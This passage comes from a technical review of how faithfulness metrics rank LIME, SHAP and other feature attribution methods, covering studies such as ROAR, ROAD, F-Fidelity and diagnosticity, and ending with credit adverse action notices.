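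LIME fitted a ridge regression to 200 samples with normally distributed noise and used a kernel width of 0.1. KernelSHAP also used 200 samples. Feature ablation replaced each feature with its mean.

The two faithfulness metrics were the faithfulness estimate and selectivity. The faithfulness estimate correlates the scores with the effects of removing each feature on its own. The paper reverses its sign so that lower is better for every metric in its tables, but the table below restores the usual sign, so higher is better. Selectivity is a deletion test where lower is better. Each row covers models within a range of F1 scores, which are given in percent and measure how well the models predict.

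| Models' F1 score and inputs | Faithfulness estimate: LIME | KernelSHAP | Ablation | Selectivity: LIME | KernelSHAP | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55, correct | 0.081 | 0.566 | 0.882 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| 70–75, correct | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| 85–90, correct | −0.082 | 0.374 | 0.907 | 0.548 | 0.563 | 0.542 |
| 95–100, correct | 0.254 | 0.276 | 0.909 | 0.299 | 0.291 | 0.280 |
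| 95–100, wrong | 0.502 | 0.209 | 0.987 | 0.296 | 0.309 | 0.297 |

The full results have 20 such groups. On the faithfulness estimate, group averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for ablation, from 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, and from −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Ablation scored highest in every group, and KernelSHAP scored higher than LIME in every group except the one in the last row of the table. That row covers inputs that very accurate models all got wrong, and there are probably few of them.

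Pereira and colleagues point out that ablation and the faithfulness estimate alter the input in similar ways. If both had used the same replacement values, ablation would have scored exactly 1, because the metric would have compared ablation's scores with identical numbers. Ablation's lead therefore provides almost no evidence that it explains these models better.

Besides unfaithfulness, another possible explanation for LIME's low scores is its settings. With 20 features and noise of 0.1 in each, a sample's squared distance from x is typically 0.2. At a width of 0.1, the original LIME kernel gives such a sample a weight of e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, which the ridge penalty can easily outweigh. The datasets also averaged about 93 features, and one had 1,776, so 200 samples gave LIME and KernelSHAP little information about each coefficient. Pereira and colleagues likewise suspect that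 the kernel width made LIME unstable.

The other explanation is that LIME returns slopes when fitted to noisy values, while the faithfulness estimate compares the scores with contributions. Consider a linear model with slopes of 3, 2 and 1, and an input whose features are −1, 1 and 1 relative to their means. Replacing each feature with its mean gives contributions of −3, 2 and 1. The correct slopes have a correlation of −0.76 with these contributions, so a perfect surrogate would score as badly unfaithful. If the study passed LIME's coefficients to the metric without converting them, as the description suggests, even accurate slopes would be expected to score near zero.

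The selectivity results fit this reading. Selectivity uses only the order of the features, and the three methods' averages never differed by more than 0.041 in any group. LIME was slightly ahead of KernelSHAP in 14 of the 20 groups, behind in five and level in one. These differences are too small to show that LIME is better, but they cast doubt on the large gap in the faithfulness estimate. The study has no random ranking for comparison, so it isn't clear whether the three rankings were equally good or whether selectivity scores barely change from one ranking to another.

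LIME outperformed SHAP in Zhou and Shah's tests on film reviews. This does not contradict the findings above, because LIME learned from sentences with missing words in those tests, not from noisy values.

### Shifting values instead of replacing them

LIME did better than SHAP in a study that changed each feature by a fixed amount instead of replacing it. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, used data on Californian house prices (8 features) and red wine quality (11 features). For each dataset, they trained 85 models and kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest. This left a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well, of 16 models for houses and 27 for wine.

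The main test adds the same amount to one feature at a time and records the size of the resulting change in the output. It then computes the rank correlation between the sizes of these changes and the sizes of the explanation's scores. Random scores would give a correlation of about zero.

| Test | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (high is better) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
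| Top feature fails to beat the bottom one (low is better) | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Ratio of the top two scores is wrong (low is better) | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

LIME's lead on the wine data is small compared with the variation between models, as SHAP's rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. LIME's lead on the housing data is larger, but all 16 models there used boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, so the result may not extend to other kinds of model.

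This test differs from the faithfulness estimate in two ways that help methods returning slopes. It ignores signs, so the mismatch in the three-feature example disappears. It also moves every feature by the same amount, however far the feature is from its average. SHAP gives a feature a small score if its value is close to average, even when shifting it would have a large effect. The result is therefore compatible with KernelSHAP's lead over LIME in Pereira and colleagues' study.

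Spieker and colleagues also found that LIME's explanations hardly differed between models. On the wine data, LIME gave nearly all 27 models the same top feature on every test input, while SHAP's top features differed in 12% of comparisons between two models. In 66% of these disagreements on the wine data, and 76% on the house data, each model was no more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was.

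The team suggests that many of SHAP's disagreements may come from the explainer rather than from real differences between the models. But it leaves open whether LIME agrees because one feature really dominates or because LIME hides differences. The second possibility is plausible because Laugel and colleagues found that LIME can hide local features behind global ones. In that case, a stable top feature would do well in a test of average sensitivity but miss what was unusual about a particular wine.

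### Changing the neighbourhood but not the metric

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same metric to compare explanations built from different sets of altered inputs. The models being explained detect attacks in records of network traffic. Ordinary sampling can create records that no network could produce, such as one whose smallest packet is larger than its largest.

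The team compared a standard version of each explainer with a "protocol-aware" version:

- LIME drew samples that respected the network protocol, and a repair step corrected values that broke the rules.
- SHAP took its replacement values from harmless traffic. Its KernelSHAP version also repaired the altered records.
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT replaced their all-zeros baseline with a real training record close to the boundary between classes.

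The metric is the correlation between the size of the attributions and the drop in the true class's score when the top-ranked features are replaced with their means. The figures are averages over four datasets.

| Model | Method | Standard | Protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
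| Neural network | LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.23 | 0.18 |

SHAP beat LIME for every model in both conditions. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT swapped second and third place on the neural network. LIME's score was the most sensitive to the change in condition and switched sign in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, including all four for the neural network.

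Realistic samples may have made LIME a better guide to the neural network's behaviour on possible records and a worse guide to its behaviour on impossible ones. The metric still replaced features with means one condition after another, and a record with some average values may break the same rules that the repaired samples obey. The results therefore do not show that realistic samples made LIME less faithful to the network. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that two models can agree on every valid record and still get different faithfulness scores if the metric uses invalid ones, but they did not measure how often their own metric used invalid records.

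SHAP's lead also comes partly from its similarity to the metric, since both substitute values from the data. The paper does not report the explainers' settings, so readers cannot check whether LIME's kernel width was reasonable. LIME's sampling and repair step also changed together, so it is impossible to tell which one affected its score.

### Contributions and weights inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) makes the comparison on internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, instead of the columns of a table. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A classifier used these features to predict whether a film review was positive. The study then increased each of 116 features inside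 GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

| Classifier | Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Classifier's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | no sign to test |

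*Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.*

For the linear classifier, SHAP did better on size and the weights did better on direction, as one would expect from a test that raises every feature. For the small neural network, SHAP again did better on size, but no method predicted direction reliably.

The way the study averaged SHAP values may also have put them at a disadvantage. In a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value for one review is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. If the study averaged signed SHAP values over its 2,000 test reviews, the result was the weight times the difference between the feature's test average and its background average. The background was a sample of only 100 reviews, so the sign of that difference would depend largely on chance.

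Scores for individual reviews matched the direction of the effects somewhat better than averaged scores did. The study set active features to zero one at a time in 100 reviews. For the linear classifier, SHAP values for the individual review correlated at 0.14 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged values. The individual values had no reliable advantage on the size of the effects (0.20, compared with 0.29 for the averaged values).

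This is only indirect evidence about surrogates. The classifier was not a local surrogate of GPT-2, because it learned from the reviews' labels rather than GPT-2's outputs and used the same weights for every review. SHAP explained the classifier, but the test measured GPT-2, so a low correlation could mean that the two models use the features differently, even if SHAP described the classifier perfectly.

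The study also found that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input agreed with one another much more closely than they agreed with the measured effects. Their rank correlations on the small neural network ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. So agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

### Which methods shared the metric's alterations

In most of these comparisons, the winning method altered the input in much the same way as the metric. Han and colleagues changed only the type of alteration, so their experiment is the strongest evidence that this similarity affects the ranking. The other studies also differ in their models, settings and units, so the pattern across them is weaker evidence.

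| Study | Metric | Method closest to the metric's alterations | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To trust or not to trust an explanation* | Local fidelity | LIME, same neighbourhood | LIME |
| *To trust or not to trust an explanation* | Local concordance | None, since the input is unaltered | SHAP |
| Han and colleagues | Change in output after zeroing | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Those three, with Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input |
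| Han and colleagues | Change in output after noise | SmoothGrad, gradient | SmoothGrad, gradient |
| Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | Validity | Permutation importance, similar replacements | Permutation importance |
| Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | Infidelity, non-standard formula | No close match | LIRME or EXS |
| Pereira and colleagues | Faithfulness estimate | Ablation, nearly identical | Ablation |
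| Pereira and colleagues | Selectivity | Ablation, but removing several features | Near tie |
| Spieker and colleagues | Rank correlation after equal shifts | LIME, if fitted without bins | LIME, narrowly on wine |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Correlation after mean replacement | SHAP, similar replacements | SHAP |
| *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* | Size of effect after raising a feature | No close match | SHAP |
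| *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* | Direction of effect after raising a feature | Linear classifier's weights | Linear classifier's weights |

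## Can any test be neutral between the two families?

To remove the advantage that a method gains by resembling the metric, researchers have repaired the altered inputs, explained models whose workings they already knew, tested the metrics themselves, and checked explanations directly against the model near x. Each approach corrects a fault but also involves a choice that can favour one family.

### Repairing the altered inputs

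Removal metrics often give the model inputs unlike its training data, such as a photograph with most of its pixels painted grey. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this makes the results ambiguous. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels may have mattered, or the model may be failing because the image is unfamiliar.

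Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that the result is unambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the features did change its output. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on an off-distribution input the output also depends on chance factors such as the random starting values of the network's weights. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves a blank symbol that never appeared in training, so the model did not learn from the data how to respond to it. Yet a removal-based explanation compares the model's response to every word with its response to that symbol.

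Hase and colleagues apply this argument to creating explanations as well as testing them. LIME fits its surrogate to the model's outputs on masked inputs, so correcting only the test would leave the surrogate fitted to equally doubtful outputs.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
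2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour, using shares from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in the method's favour.

They trained five models for each method and share of pixels removed, and averaged the results. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 76.7% on intact images. With a random 90% of the pixels missing, it was 0.5% without retraining and 63.5% with it. Most of the fall without retraining therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with such images, not from a lack of usable information.

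Retraining also changed the results for the explanation methods. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients had seemed to work in the ordinary test, but under ROAR they did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients, did far better than random.

However, ROAR tests a different model from the one the method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that redundant features can hide the effect of removing a feature. For example, the original model gives homeowners a high credit score and ignores age. If the evaluator deletes home ownership from the data, a retrained model can use age instead and still put 80 of the 100 people in the right group. An explanation that named home ownership was correct about the original model, but ROAR would understate how much that model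 relied on it. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether one applicant's explanation is faithful.

A further problem is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports. Suppose a model has to predict whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the evaluator greys out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The retrained model can then predict the side from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

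They separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Here C is the correct class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side determines how accurate the retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure, and the second is the information in the mask's shape. The third term offsets the second, but it is zero if the model can recover the mask from the image, as it can when every removed pixel is the same grey.

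The leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks from one method reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill in removed pixels so that they are hard to spot. Each one becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where removed pixels touch, their values depend on each other, so the software solves for them together.

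With a fixed grey filling and retraining, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight methods (rank correlation −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. The version without retraining, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

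Agreement between the two removal orders does not prove that either ranking is right. Rong and colleagues note that one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, in which case perfect agreement would be undesirable. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. The evaluator still has to choose what replaces the removed values. Averaging neighbouring pixels suits photographs, but the columns of a loan application have no comparable neighbours to average.

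### Training the model on masked inputs

Another repair is to train the model on masked inputs as well as complete ones. During training, Hase and colleagues added a copy of each text with between 50% and 95% of its words masked at random. Random masks carry no information about the class, so they avoid ROAR's leak. The evaluator can also explain and test the same model. Training this way lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

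The change affected the gap between a surrogate method, LIME, and an attribution method, Integrated Gradients. The table gives LIME's lead in percentage points, calculated from their results.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, masked copies added | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, masked copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 23.8 | 5.8 | 48.2 | 32.1 |
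| BoolQ | 18.6 | 10.6 | 35.2 | 24.1 |
| Evidence Inference | 17.3 | 11.9 | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| FEVER | 10.0 | 4.6 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| MultiRC | 18.4 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 16.7 |

LIME's lead shrank in all ten comparisons. This suggests that part of its advantage depended on how the models responded to unfamiliar inputs, although the two kinds of training also produce different models. LIME also masked words in the same way as the metrics did, so its remaining lead is not neutral evidence in its favour.

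*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea. It fine-tunes an existing model on randomly masked inputs, then removes a random part of the top-ranked features. The test never removes a larger share of the input than was masked during fine-tuning.

To check the metric, they added increasing amounts of random noise to a reasonable explanation and assumed that more noise makes an explanation worse. In the table below, 1 means a metric ranked the six versions correctly and −1 means it ranked them backwards. The starting explanations came from squared SmoothGrad and from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal image features.

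| Images and starting explanation | Ordinary removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

These are results for removing the top-ranked features. When the test kept those features and removed others, all three metrics ranked the versions perfectly.

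The negative figures are alarming because they mean a metric scored the noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity avoids this failure here. But the experiment compares each explanation only with noisier copies of itself, and none of the original explanations came from a surrogate. It therefore shows that F-Fidelity can detect noise, but does not test whether it can compare LIME fairly with Integrated Gradients. The evaluator must also choose how much of the input to mask during the extra training.

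Avoiding off-distribution inputs would not remove every conflict between the families. Consider the earlier model f = 10 × min(x₁, 0.5) + 2x₂, explained at (1, 1). If the training data cover all values from 0 to 1 evenly, setting x₁ to zero gives an ordinary input. The attribution still scores better on the removal metric, and the narrow surrogate still has the lower error within 0.2 of the explained input.

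### Models with known answers

If an explanation of an opaque model fails a test, the explanation may be wrong or the model may be behaving oddly. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations*, calls this the blame problem. For example, a researcher might train a network on synthetic loan data in which only income matters. If an explanation then names the applicant's postcode, it could be mistaken, or the network could have picked up a chance pattern in the postcodes. Akhavan Rahnama prefers tests on interpretable models, where the evaluator can read the correct explanation from the model itself, though he accepts that these tests also have limitations.

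*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, by Carmichael and Scheirer, uses models that are sums of terms, each of which depends on one feature or a small group. A term's value at the explained input is its true contribution. When several features share a term, the test compares the sum of their scores with that term's value.

The table gives the cosine distance between each explanation and the true contributions, where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles. The "curve" models add up smooth curves, and the networks add up the outputs of smaller networks. LIME and MAPLE are the surrogate methods.

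| Dataset and model | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, curves | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| Boston housing, network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.431 |
| COMPAS, curves | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 |
| FICO credit, curves | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| FICO credit, network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 |

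SHAP also did best on 2,000 artificial formulas, but every method got worse as features and interactions multiplied.

This looks like a decisive win for SHAP, but algebra nearly guarantees it. If a term f_i uses only feature i, the Shapley value with marginal replacement is

φ_i = f_i(x_i) − average of f_i over the background data.

Before scoring SHAP, Carmichael and Scheirer add back the average of the true contribution. The result is f_i(x_i), which is exactly the true contribution that SHAP is scored against. The same holds for a group of features that share a term, because of completeness. SHAP's error should therefore be close to zero apart from sampling noise.

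The conversion for surrogates is less helpful because it multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. Suppose one term is 2(x − 10), the background average of x is 10, and the explained input has x = 11. The term's true contribution is 2. SHAP's score is also 2, and it stays correct when the term's average of zero is added back. For a surrogate with the correct slope of 2, the conversion gives 2 × 11 = 22. Offsets like this may explain some of the surrogates' large errors, so the table does not show that their slopes were wrong.

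Some earlier tests used the coefficients of the linear model being explained as ground truth, which Carmichael and Scheirer call inappropriate for LIME and SHAP. They are right about SHAP, because its scores are contributions rather than slopes. But LIME's coefficients are slopes when it fits unbinned numeric features, and in that case the linear model's coefficients are the natural ground truth.

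Even when the model is fully known, the tester must choose whether to score explanations against its weights or its features' contributions. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂, explained at (1, 10) with a baseline of zeros, a perfect surrogate would return the weights, (3, 1), which rank x₁ first, while a perfect attribution would return the contributions, (3, 10), which rank x₂ first. The cosine distance between the two is 0.42, so either explanation would look badly unfaithful if scored against the other. Han and colleagues' model-recovery test uses the weights, while Barr and colleagues used contributions for their logistic regressions.

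An evaluator can avoid the problem of units by using a list of features as the key. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, do this with decision trees, where the key contains every feature on the path that the input follows. They measure recall, the share of those features that an explanation finds, and precision, the share of its highly ranked features that are on the path. When they compared LIME and SHAP, they could not identify either as better.

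But a feature on the path need not have affected the output. In one of their trees, a path predicts "diabetic" for patients with a glucose level below 127.5 and more than five pregnancies. A patient whose glucose level rose from 100 to 110 would stay on that path. A narrow surrogate would correctly give glucose a coefficient of zero, yet the key lists glucose as a feature the explanation should find. An attribution could also give it zero, if the baseline patient's glucose level is below 127.5 too. The key therefore lists the features tested along the path, which neither family was designed to identify.

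### Testing the metrics themselves

Metrics can also be unreliable in their own right. Rong and colleagues report that Tomsett and colleagues (2020) found "alarmingly low" agreement among evaluation strategies that do not retrain the model. Low agreement suggests that some metrics are unreliable, but it does not show which ones.

Chan and colleagues (2022) proposed a direct test called diagnosticity. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, give the formula as

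D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v),

where F is the metric and u and v are two explanations. In practice, u comes from a real explanation method and v consists of random scores. Chan and colleagues found comprehensiveness and sufficiency more diagnostic than the other metrics they tried.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, by Zhao and Aletras, reports less encouraging figures. Across four text datasets and five attribution methods, comprehensiveness scored the real explanation as better only 39% of the time, and sufficiency 35%. Both figures are below the 50% expected by chance, although the formula counts ties as failures. Zhao and Aletras also tested "soft" versions of the metrics, which blank out part of each word's numerical code in proportion to the word's score instead of deleting whole words. With these versions,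 the figures rose to 53% for comprehensiveness and 46% for sufficiency.

A metric could have perfect diagnosticity and still favour one family. In the two-feature model, the removal metric can rank the attribution above random scores, and the narrow approximation metric can do the same for the surrogate. Both metrics would pass, but they would still rank the attribution and the surrogate in opposite orders. Measuring diagnosticity also requires assuming that the real method is more faithful than chance, which is part of what a faithfulness metric should establish.

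Zaman and Srivastava replace the random explanations with ones that are wrong for a known reason. They edit a language model's stored facts to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. Both versions answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it stores that she is a researcher and the other because it stores that she is a lawyer. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

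They tested seven metrics this way, and all of them often failed to beat a random baseline. These metrics judge explanations written in sentences, so the result is not direct evidence about LIME or SHAP. The same design might work for feature scores, but the researcher would still have to decide whether the known difference between two models should appear as a difference in slopes or in contributions.

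A metric's own settings can change the ranking too. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three explanation methods on handwritten digits. One method ranked last when the metric replaced pixels with random noise and first when it blurred them. Both replacements are common in published work. The paper showed that a researcher could search through accepted settings for one that favours a chosen method, and no reader could call that setting wrong, because there is no correct explanation to check it against.

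### Sampling the neighbourhood directly

The simplest test is to agree on a neighbourhood, sample inputs from it, and compare the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs. This makes the choice of neighbourhood explicit. But the test needs a rule for turning attribution scores into predictions, and if the neighbourhood is very small, there may be nothing to measure.

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on 50 photographs in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*. They treated each explanation's scores as slopes starting from f(x) and altered each image by roughly as much as switching one pixel from white to black. With random alterations, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all averaged an error of 0.00 to two decimal places. When the team searched for nearby images that lowered the output,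 the errors rose to between 0.11 and 0.15, but the methods differed from each other by less than the results varied between images.

The deletion test moved the same photographs much farther from the originals than the local test did. For Grad-CAM, the average distance was more than a hundred times as large. Both tests are presented as measures of correctness, but they evaluate the model on very different inputs.

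An outside auditor faces a harder problem, because she may be unable to run the model on inputs she chooses. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how an auditor or a group of users can pool the predictions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. They prove that this can require a very large number of cases, especially when the explanations cover small regions and the inputs have many features.

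A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, the data are spread evenly, and an explanation applies to inputs within 0.1 of x on every feature. This neighbourhood is 0.2 wide on each of the d features, so a random input falls inside it with probability 0.2^d. If the explanation is wrong for 5% of the inputs there, the auditor needs 59 neighbours to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

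| Features | Share of inputs in the neighbourhood | Cases needed, on average, to find 59 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1,475 |
| 5 | 0.032% | About 184,000 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | About 576 million |

Real data points cluster, so a typical applicant has more neighbours than this. But an applicant with unusual circumstances may have hardly any, and may also have the most reason to doubt her explanation.

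An auditor who can query the model freely avoids the shortage by making 59 altered copies of the applicant's record. The copies may be off-distribution, so the auditor has to decide how to keep them realistic. Widening the neighbourhood instead brings in more real cases, but a surrogate that was accurate close to the applicant may fail in the wider region, which it was not built to cover.

### Does reporting several metrics help?

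Since no single test is neutral, an evaluator might report many. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking explanation methods across a range of a metric's settings, which makes it harder to win by choosing one convenient setting. But someone still has to choose the range, and an average over different kinds of test depends on how many of each kind it includes.

This can change the winner in the two-feature model. The attribution beats the narrow surrogate on removal and on the error from 0 to 1, and the surrogate wins on the error within 0.2. Over these three tests, the attribution has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Adding the errors within 0.1 and within 0.3 gives the surrogate two more wins, because it is exact in both regions. Its average rank becomes 1.4 against the attribution's 1.6, although neither explanation has changed.

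Reporting each metric separately is more useful than averaging them, because it shows where each explanation succeeds and fails. It can also expose a useless explanation that happens to suit one metric. Xu-Darme and colleagues included a fake method that returns the same map for every photograph, marking everything except one corner as important. It scored perfectly on a metric that hides the parts of the image marked as unimportant, because there was almost nothing to hide. It also scored perfectly on a standard stability test, but came last on deletion and on the local prediction test.

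Using several metrics can therefore rule out an explanation that does worse than a rival on every relevant test. When the results conflict, as they do for the attribution and the surrogate above, adding more metrics can show the conflict but not resolve it. The extra metrics are also not necessarily independent. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and the deletion curve all remove features in ranked order, so a method that wins on all three may have benefited from the same choice three times.

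## Which explanation and which metric suit which use?

When metrics conflict, the evaluator has to consider what the user will do with the explanation. The refused loan applicant might ask four questions about her score of 0.30, and each needs a different quantity and a different test.

| Her question | Quantity needed | Inputs for the test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did I score below a typical applicant? | Contributions relative to that applicant | Mixtures of the two applications | Debt −0.30, income −0.02 |
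| What if I paid off £1,000 of debt? | Slope near her application | Applications within about £1,000 of hers | No change |
| What would get me the loan? | Nearest approved applications | The changed application itself | Pay off £8,400, or earn £20,000 more |
| Does the model use debt at all? | Any change in output as debt varies | The full range of debts, for many applicants | Yes, between £5,000 and £10,000 |

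The comparison with a typical applicant needs an attribution and a removal metric that both use that applicant as the baseline. If the user relies on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, infidelity over masks is a better test. But no experiment on the model can confirm how Shapley values divide an effect that two features produce together. In the fraud example, the model's four outputs are the same whether the country is assigned 0.45 or 0.60 of the total rise of 0.70, so only the Shapley axioms determine the division.

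To predict the effect of small changes to an input, a user needs a surrogate fitted to changes of the size they have in mind, and can test it by measuring local fidelity on inputs of the same kind that were not used to fit it. If they have only one change in mind, running the model once on the changed input is more accurate than using any surrogate.

Neither feature attributions nor local surrogates directly show what would reverse the decision. A counterfactual explanation does, by finding the nearest input that gets a different decision. The narrow surrogate correctly implies that £20,000 more income would be enough, but its coefficient of zero for debt means it misses the easier route of paying off debt. The attribution points to debt but doesn't show how much of it she must pay off. Both can suggest which changes to try, and running the model on a proposed change shows whether it works.

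It is easier to prove that a model uses a feature than to prove that it doesn't. A change in output when only that feature changes proves that the model uses it, as does a nonzero gradient or a nonzero Shapley value computed exactly with marginal replacement. A zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, since debt has a slope of zero at £15,000 and gender had a Shapley value of zero in the admissions model that used it. With conditional replacement, even a nonzero Shapley value doesn't prove use, because an unused feature can get one by being correlated with a feature the model does use.

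A fifth question some users have is what drives the real outcome, rather than the model's prediction. Neither family of methods answers it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. In simulations with known relationships, the explanations were often right on average but sometimes badly wrong, even for accurate models.

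A faithful explanation can mislead about which features are related to the outcome. Suppose a model predicts fever from room temperature and a skin sensor, whose reading is the patient's temperature plus an effect of room heat. An accurate model subtracts that effect, so a faithful explanation gives room temperature a nonzero score although it is unrelated to fever. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) calls such features suppressor variables and reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give them importance.

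### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, lenders must send refused applicants an adverse action notice that gives the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues trace this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, and the interpretation prescribes no single method for choosing the reasons. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty remains.

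Requiring lenders to state reasons in the notices is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant's profile as the reference.
3. Divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and the reference among the factors, using Shapley values with the reference as a fixed baseline. The risk score is the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.
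4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues built a version of faithfulness correlation to match this procedure. It draws groups of factors using Shapley kernel probabilities, replaces the factors in each group with their reference values, and records how far the risk score falls. The notice's faithfulness is the correlation between these falls and the share of the notice's named factors that each group contains.

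In their four-factor example, late payments add 3 to the risk score and inquiries add 2.5, while credit history and credit use add 4 only in combination. The table shows how much the correlation depends on the grouping by giving it for two possible notices, first with the procedure's groups and then with single factors.

| Factors named in the notice | Groups drawn with the Shapley kernel | One factor at a time |
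|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 0.69 | −0.96 |
| Credit history, credit use | 0.43 | 0.96 |

The formula is the same in both columns, but the preferred notice changes.

The setting helps to choose the reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval standard, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to see where they fell short. One of the regulator's two example methods also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants. The case for a reference near the standard therefore rests mainly on the notice's purpose.

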